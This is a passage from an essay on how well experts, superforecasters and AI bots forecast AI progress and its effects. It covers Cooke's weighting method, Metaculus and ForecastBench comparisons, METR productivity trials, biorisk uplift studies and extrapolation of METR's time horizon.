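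Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman for why expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. Treisman thinks expertise adds most when the causes are fairly regular, but not so regular that outsiders can see them too. A country needs certain materials, skills and money to build a nuclear weapon, and its leaders must want one enough to risk sanctions. Borders change in many different ways, and few people are experts on secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada at once.

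### The Goldilocks zone

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics hoping to find questions in what they call the *Goldilocks zone* of difficulty. Nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead, and anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb, so neither question would separate good forecasters from bad ones. Slow-moving risks with known causes fall between these extremes. For example, a structural engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

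For this study, Tetlock and colleagues looked for outcomes that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Another version, which *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* attributes to Tetlock and two co-authors, is to choose questions whose answer looks between 10% and 90% likely beforehand. Much of the nuclear list would fail that test, because the specialists' average 25-year forecast was below 10% for Taiwan, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Saudi Arabia.

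Identifying the questions where expertise helps takes some forecasting skill. Tetlock and colleagues note that if every nuclear question had been as hard as the one about Iran, which both groups put close to 50%, expertise would have added almost nothing. A suitable AI question might be which countries will have a data centre drawing more than a gigawatt of power by 2031. The prerequisites (chips, electricity, money and permits) are fairly well known, and a specialist can see how far along each country is. The question of which company will lead the industry in 2050 looks more like the one about the president.

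### How far to trust the 25-year result

The study is small, as the researchers acknowledge. It had 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 border specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below about 5% down to zero, and 65% of all their answers were zero. An organiser could not use this scale to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

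The main significance test also overstates the amount of independent evidence. It compares the two groups on 126 items, but these are 42 questions, each asked at three time horizons, and most of the countries appear in both years. All the nuclear successes come from three countries. Someone who understood South Asia and North Korea well in 1988 or 1997 would have had most of the specialists' advantage.

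To see how much the specialists' lead depended on luck, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a nuclear bomb, and the lead grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired the bomb, the lead shrank a little but remained.

The specialists' lead in forecasting nuclear war was more fragile, because experts who give a rare disaster a lower probability than others do will look more skilful until it happens. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, and over the 10- and 25-year forecasts together the specialists scored 0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 against 0.73.

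The study also suggests a cheap check on long-range answers. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A forecaster who gives an event 10% over five years and thinks the risk is steady should give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. An organiser can ask for forecasts over two or three horizons and question anyone whose answers don't match a steady risk. They may have a good reason, since AI risks need not be steady.

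### Cooke's classical model

Tetlock's results describe groups of experts. They don't tell an organiser which members of a particular panel to trust, and reputation is a poor guide. Roger Cooke's method, the *classical model*, finds out by giving the panel a test:

1. The organiser writes test questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not.
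2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the four bins.
4. The organiser counts where the true answers fell and gives the expert a calibration score.
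5. The organiser also gives an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
6. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
7. The organiser uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions that matter.

For the calibration score, let *p*ᵢ be the expected share of answers in bin *i* and *s*ᵢ the share that fell there. The mismatch is:

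*M* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 2*NM* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *N* is the number of test questions. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. A score near 1 means the answers fell in almost exactly the expected proportions, and a score of 0.01 means a perfectly calibrated expert would show this much mismatch only about 1% of the time.

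The information score compares the expert with someone who knows nothing except the range of possible values. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that range covered by bin *i*, it is:

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

Suppose three experts forecast 20 benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the sums simple, each expert gives the same range every time, with a median of 50.

| Expert | Range from 5% to 95% | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
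|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 to 80 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 39% |
| Bolder | 30 to 70 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 60% |
| Overconfident | 40 to 60 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 1% |

The overconfident expert gives by far the most precise answers but gets almost no weight, because 8 of the 20 true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have. The bolder expert missed four, which can easily happen by chance, and gets the most weight because their answers are more informative than the cautious expert's. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so experts can't increase their weight by pretending to be sure.

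### Weights against a plain average

Giving every expert the same weight takes less work than using Cooke's weights, since nobody has to write or answer test questions. Researchers have argued for years about whether Cooke's weights are worth the extra work. The weights do well on the questions used to calculate them, but this is weak evidence, because they favour whoever happened to do well on those questions. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the test questions and check them on the rest, which is called cross-validation.

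Robert Clemen tested the expert weights in a 2008 comment on Cooke's method by leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for them. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against the weights. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, so the bad answer counts for more in the forecast of that question.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set experts' weights from 80% of the test questions in each of 33 professional studies and checked them on the other 20%, over every possible split. The weighted combination scored higher than the plain average on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001.

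The product obscures a trade-off between calibration and informativeness. On the held-out questions, the weighted combination's calibration score was about 75% of the plain average's, but its product was higher because it was about twice as informative. Averaging everyone's distributions equally tends to produce a wide range that is seldom wrong but may be too vague to use. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises might reasonably prefer the plain average, while one choosing between two fraud budgets might prefer the weighted combination's narrower range.

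Later work strengthened the case that some experts forecast better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly shuffled answers among the experts within each panel. The shuffled panels almost never showed differences between experts as large as the real ones, so luck alone does not explain who did well. They also found that, for a single best guess, taking the median of the equally weighted distributions improved on averaging the experts' medians by 46%, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. An organiser can therefore get most of the benefit without performance weights by asking for ranges and averaging the whole distributions.

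Cooke co-wrote both of the favourable studies. Cross-validation shows only that the weights carry over from some test questions to others. Whether they also carry over to the questions the organiser cares about depends on how similar those questions are to the test questions.

### Are there good test questions for AI?

There are plenty of test questions for short-range forecasts of AI capabilities. An organiser could ask experts to predict how a model released last week will score on benchmarks it hasn't yet been run on, or what METR's next time-horizon estimate will be. Fraud specialists could estimate last quarter's losses at a bank that has the figures but hasn't published them. Unpublished answers are safer than old ones because an expert with an AI assistant can look up almost anything already online.

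The questions used to weight experts need to be close to the real target. Skill at forecasting one kind of outcome doesn't necessarily carry over to another, so a good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't justify giving an expert extra weight on cybercrime losses, let alone on how governments will react to them.

Cooke's calibration score treats the test questions as independent, but experts' errors on AI questions tend to be correlated. If one new training method raises scores on ten benchmarks at once, an expert who didn't foresee the method could guess too low on all ten. The formula would count that as ten errors when it was closer to one, and would give a high score to anyone who happened to be optimistic that month. Spreading the questions over different topics and several months would help.

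Human-level AI and extinction have no close equivalents on which experts could be tested. An organiser could still ask a panel on these subjects twenty questions about benchmarks and calculate each expert's weight to two decimal places, but the weights would only measure how well each expert understands benchmarks.

### Professionals against bots

Even a panel with a good record may not be worth its cost if a machine can do the same work. Since 2024, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run tournaments in which AI bots and its professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. Metaculus compares the pooled forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

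*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each season. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

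On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time.

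That doesn't prove the teams are equal. On the 99 questions both teams answered in spring, Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval that ran from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to leading by 2.4. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, so the poor bots seem to have lowered the team's score. An organiser who averages several chatbots' answers to the same question, without choosing the chatbots carefully, may get a much worse result than the headline one.

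Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

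With so few questions, luck plays a large part in who wins any one season. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Rankings can also overstate a bot's skill because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

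### The ForecastBench dispute

People have argued more about ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

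Eight days later Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that all the human scores came from one session in July 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI systems with old human forecasts on different questions. The institute had listed this among its caveats. It adjusts for question difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

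A new round won't answer the complaint about teamwork unless the format changes. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and had little chance to update. Forecasters at Good Judgment normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. This objection matters most to anyone planning a structured panel, since discussion and revision are part of its purpose. ForecastBench shows that machines can match the median of people working separately.

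Good Judgment also suspects that AI models are copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and an earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it saw. Repeating the betting odds on an election can produce a fairly accurate forecast, but it adds no information to the odds.

 

No reply from the institute addresses the copying charge, but an independent analysis does. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market prices the entrants had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better once Dominus allowed for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Copying is therefore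 a fair worry about most of the machines, but it doesn't distinguish the best one from the superforecasters. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), however, concludes that frontier language models contribute almost nothing of their own, and that superforecasters contribute at least ten times as much.

Whether bots copy market prices matters to an organiser because most questions for an AI panel have no market price. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfection scores 100. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Those models lacked the search tools and multi-step procedures of the leading systems, so the best bots probably lose less without the price. In the Metaculus tournaments, bots matched the Pros without seeing the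 Pros' forecasts.

Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that the questions differ from those its clients bring. One of the market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, but clients rarely pay for help with that kind of question and instead ask about new risks with few data. Good Judgment says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters on client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also pointed to the Metaculus Pros, who had won every comparison published by then, but the 2026 results have weakened that argument considerably.

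### What bots leave for a panel

For ordinary questions that resolve within a few months, a good bot should now be a third baseline, alongside "no change" and the trend line. It is cheap enough to run before convening a panel. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour, and describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. A panel can still add something if its members have information that no bot can read, such as a laboratory's unpublished results or a bank's internal fraud figures.

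The scored comparisons provide much less evidence about questions that resolve years from now, because nobody has had time to score a modern bot on them. They also provide little evidence about conditional questions, such as how much higher fraud losses would be if AI progress were rapid, which Alexander lists as an open challenge for AI forecasters.

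## Questions that a test or a trial can answer

When someone could answer a question by measuring before the decision is due, measuring is better than asking a panel or a bot. Organisations still put such questions to experts, sometimes for good reasons. In a few cases, a measurement is now available to compare with what the experts believed.

### The OECD's expert ratings

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wants to tell governments how AI compares with human skills so that they can plan education and employment policy. Its AI and the Future of Skills project started by showing computer scientists tests written for people and asking whether AI could pass them. According to Baret, Révai and colleagues, the project preferred experts to AI benchmarks because most benchmarks covered narrow tasks, missed skills that matter for people, and often gave no comparison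 with human performance.

In a 2016 pilot, experts met for two days to go through 113 questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers literacy and numeracy. They answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could solve each question, assuming a team had a year and $1 million to prepare a system using existing techniques. The pilot and its 2021 follow-up relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts. In the follow-ups, experts rated the questions online, discussed their ratings in a three-hour video meeting, and could then revise them, but nobody did.

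In 2022 the project tried a much larger group, using science questions from PISA, the OECD's school test. The team approached 170 experienced researchers and at least 19 graduate students, and 33 people completed the survey, 15 of them students. Among the researchers who had shown interest, more than half of those offered €800 completed it, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report.

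The experts' ratings varied widely in every round, and kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low. Agreement improved after the 2016 round on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions. When the experts discussed numeracy, they broadly agreed about what AI could do, but they had understood the rating task differently. Some rated a system built to answer exactly those questions, while others rated one with the general ability that the questions test. Experts also knew the latest results in their own field but not in others, so a language specialist could underrate AI on a question with a picture.

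The OECD tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions. It dropped the $1 million budget, which some experts thought unrealistic, and replaced the yes, no or maybe answers with a confidence scale. It also added sample questions and a document explaining what each test measured. Experts understood the task better, but their ratings still didn't agree closely enough. Even a small panel took more time and money than the team had expected, which was a problem because the OECD wanted to repeat the exercise every few years.

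The experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, so the project decided to use those results directly. In 2016, someone would have had to build a system to find out whether AI could pass the adult skills test. Today's general-purpose models can attempt such questions without modification, so anyone with access to the test can give it to a model and mark the answers.

The OECD now uses its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities, from language to handling objects, and more than 50 experts worked on them over five years, according to OECD (2025), *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 5 means full human capacity, according to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. OECD (2026) has since matched the indicators to occupations. Experts still help to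 design the scales and interpret the evidence. They may also be asked for ratings again, because benchmark data are scarce for social reasoning and physical dexterity. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* lists formal expert surveys among the planned next steps.

### Forecasts of a software trial

The OECD's experts judged what AI could do alone. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, ran a trial of how much AI helps people and collected forecasts of the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools and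 measured how long the work took.

| Source | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast beforehand | −24% |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| "No change" baseline | 0% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers took 19% longer with AI, so a forecast of "no change" would have been off by 19 percentage points. The developers' own forecast was off by 43 points and the economists' by 58. The measurement is imprecise because only 16 developers took part, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. But even if the true figure was 2%, the economists' forecast was off by 41 points.

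The two groups of outside experts had detailed descriptions of the trial and a small cash incentive to be accurate. Earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster, so a forecast of a little under 40% was reasonable for someone who used those experiments as the reference class (the set of similar past cases). But the experiments turned out to be a poor guide to work on large, mature projects that the developers already knew well.

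The developers were much better at forecasting how long a task would take than at forecasting how much AI would change that time. For tasks where they could use AI, their forecasts correlated at 0.64 with the actual times. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point about feedback, because a developer who uses AI on a task finds out how long it took but never how long it would have taken without AI. Developers may therefore learn very little about how much time AI tools save, even after months of using them.

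The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, so it is not a current figure. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now seemed to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

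METR does not trust those numbers either, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks that were assigned that way. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the real speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this view. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected a large saving, which is the kind they were holding back.

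METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Developers in that trial had overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, so the survey is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

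The newest experiment avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same AI training script run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared the two models with each other on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster either makes people than working without AI.

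### Biological risk

Experts expected too much of AI in the developer trial, but too little in a study of biological risk at about the same time. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked, among other things, when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

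Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought no AI model would match the top team until after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that the model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the institute, models had probably reached a second capability in the survey too.

The test and models that could take it already existed, so an organiser could have measured the models' performance before asking experts when AI would match the virologists. The experts would then have had more time for a question the test could not answer, which is how much such an AI would raise the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Turning test scores into risk estimates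 is a separate problem, but experts may not give the 1.5% estimate much thought if they believe AI is at least five years from matching the virologists.

A good test score does not prove that a model helps an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models give such help, run with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, all of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core laboratory tasks.

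For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results before they were in. The table gives each group's median forecasts. The medians for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
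| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists knew the most about the work and may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner.

The ranking also depends on whether the organiser cares about the success rate itself or about AI's effect on it. The virologists were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. In the trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result rules out neither forecast of AI's effect.

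That interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. A standard formula gives the number of people, *n*, that a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, roughly four times as many as this one had. About 105 in each group would have been enough if the forecasters' overall medians of 12% and 27% had been right. Overoptimistic forecasts can therefore lead an organiser to run too small a trial.

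The trial's main outcome showed no advantage from AI, but there were signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the AI group. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that AI made no difference.

In these cases, experts underestimated what a model could do on a test and overestimated what people could do with a model. If an organiser had raised the forecasts for the novice trial to correct for the underestimate on the virology test, those forecasts would have been less accurate. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to make any standard correction for expert bias look risky.

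After the forecasters learned the result, their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. Anyone who repeats the trial can score those forecasts too.

### What would a test cost?

Morgan's rule is that research comes before elicitation. For a question about AI, this means asking about the cost and duration of a test before convening a panel.

Running an existing benchmark on a released model is usually cheap, but building a good benchmark is not. METR describes surveys as cheap and randomised trials as very expensive, but payments to participants differed less than that suggests. The 2025 trial paid developers $150 an hour for tasks that averaged two hours, or about $74,000 in total. About 70% of the people in the 2026 survey received an average of $200, or roughly $49,000 in total. Staff time probably accounts for much of the remaining difference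 in cost, since METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand for the trial.

Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. The novice trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. A ministry that had to decide on new safeguards by September 2025 could have had a virology test score, but not the trial's result. It might reasonably have asked a panel to forecast that result, as long as it remembered how wrong such forecasts can be.

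When a trial is planned, it is also worth asking experts to predict the result, even if nobody needs their forecasts for a decision. This adds little to the cost and produces the kind of question AI panels lack, one on which forecasts can be scored. With several such questions, an organiser could weight experts by Cooke's method, or test whether a panel predicts AI's effects more accurately than a forecast of "no change".

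### What a test leaves open

A test usually answers a narrower question than the one a decision-maker has in mind. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to more than 17%, a far clearer benefit than in the laboratory trial. A government that saw only one of the two results could misjudge how much AI helps novices.

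Office work has a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the group's index of AI capabilities. A gain at one stage of a job may also not lead to an equal gain in the finished work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the code took longer to review and needed more revisions.

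Results also go out of date quickly. Within a year of METR's first trial, its participants had different tools and some refused to work without them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A test result should therefore state the model and the date. Poor scores go out of date faster than good ones, because a later model may pass a test that an earlier one failed, whereas a pass shows that at least one model could already do the task.

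People still have to interpret test scores, and the OECD points out that even AI researchers are unsure how benchmark results relate to performance on real tasks. Better data do not always resolve disagreements about what a result means. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

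METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A panel could reasonably be asked to choose between them, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside experts would have less evidence than METR did.

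## Forecasts of AI capabilities against trend lines

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so questions about what AI will be able to do next year need a forecast. Many of these questions are about benchmarks, whose past scores anyone can extrapolate for free, and the evidence so far doesn't show that panels do better than extrapolation. Most forecasters have expected too little progress. But extrapolation requires choosing which trend to continue, as with the cybercrime figures, and here two defensible choices can give answers that differ more than tenfold.

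### The 2022 tournament

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. One of the institute's summaries lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts swap the two numbers. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate, because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

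By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH (problems from high-school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

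| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, scored as yes or no, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. The four results were not independent, because better language models improved all of them at once. If they had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 according to the experts'.

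The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but perhaps only because they expected more of technology in general. The same optimism made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

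The typical forecaster in either group did not outperform a forecast of "no change" or a continued trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain. The medians may have beaten "no change", though the evidence is weak, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The institute's summary combines all 38 questions in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether trend lines also did better on the AI questions. There are reasons to expect they didn't. The baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI scores changed quickly between 2022 and 2025, so a forecast of "no change" must have done badly on them, and a benchmark that is only a year or two old has hardly any trend to continue.

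In an earlier contest, in mid-2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had superforecasters predict the best MMLU and MATH scores for June 2022. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. They expected MATH to rise from about 7% to about 13%, and it reached 50%. Their forecasts beat "no change" on both benchmarks, missing by 11 points instead of 24 on MMLU and by 37 instead of 43 on MATH, but the MATH forecast would have been useless for planning. Extrapolation would probably have failed on MATH too, since "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had looked at how accuracy rose with model size and concluded that bigger models alone would not get far.

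Steinhardt's own forecasts improved with feedback. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the scores for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of both forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Experience with benchmarks didn't prepare researchers for every advance, however. AI researchers surveyed a few months before ChatGPT's release thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay.

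### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

Of all the trend lines in AI, METR's time horizon gets the most attention, and people have made enough forecasts of it to compare with simple extrapolation. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take when they succeed. Then it fits a curve for each AI model, which in simplified form is:

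P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

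The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is:

*h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, twenty months later in November 2026. METR (2026) has since published faster doubling times for more recent periods, and the table shows how much the projection depends on which doubling time is used.

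| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025, as first published | 7 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | Estimated in November 2026 | 47 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, estimated in January 2026 | 115 hours |

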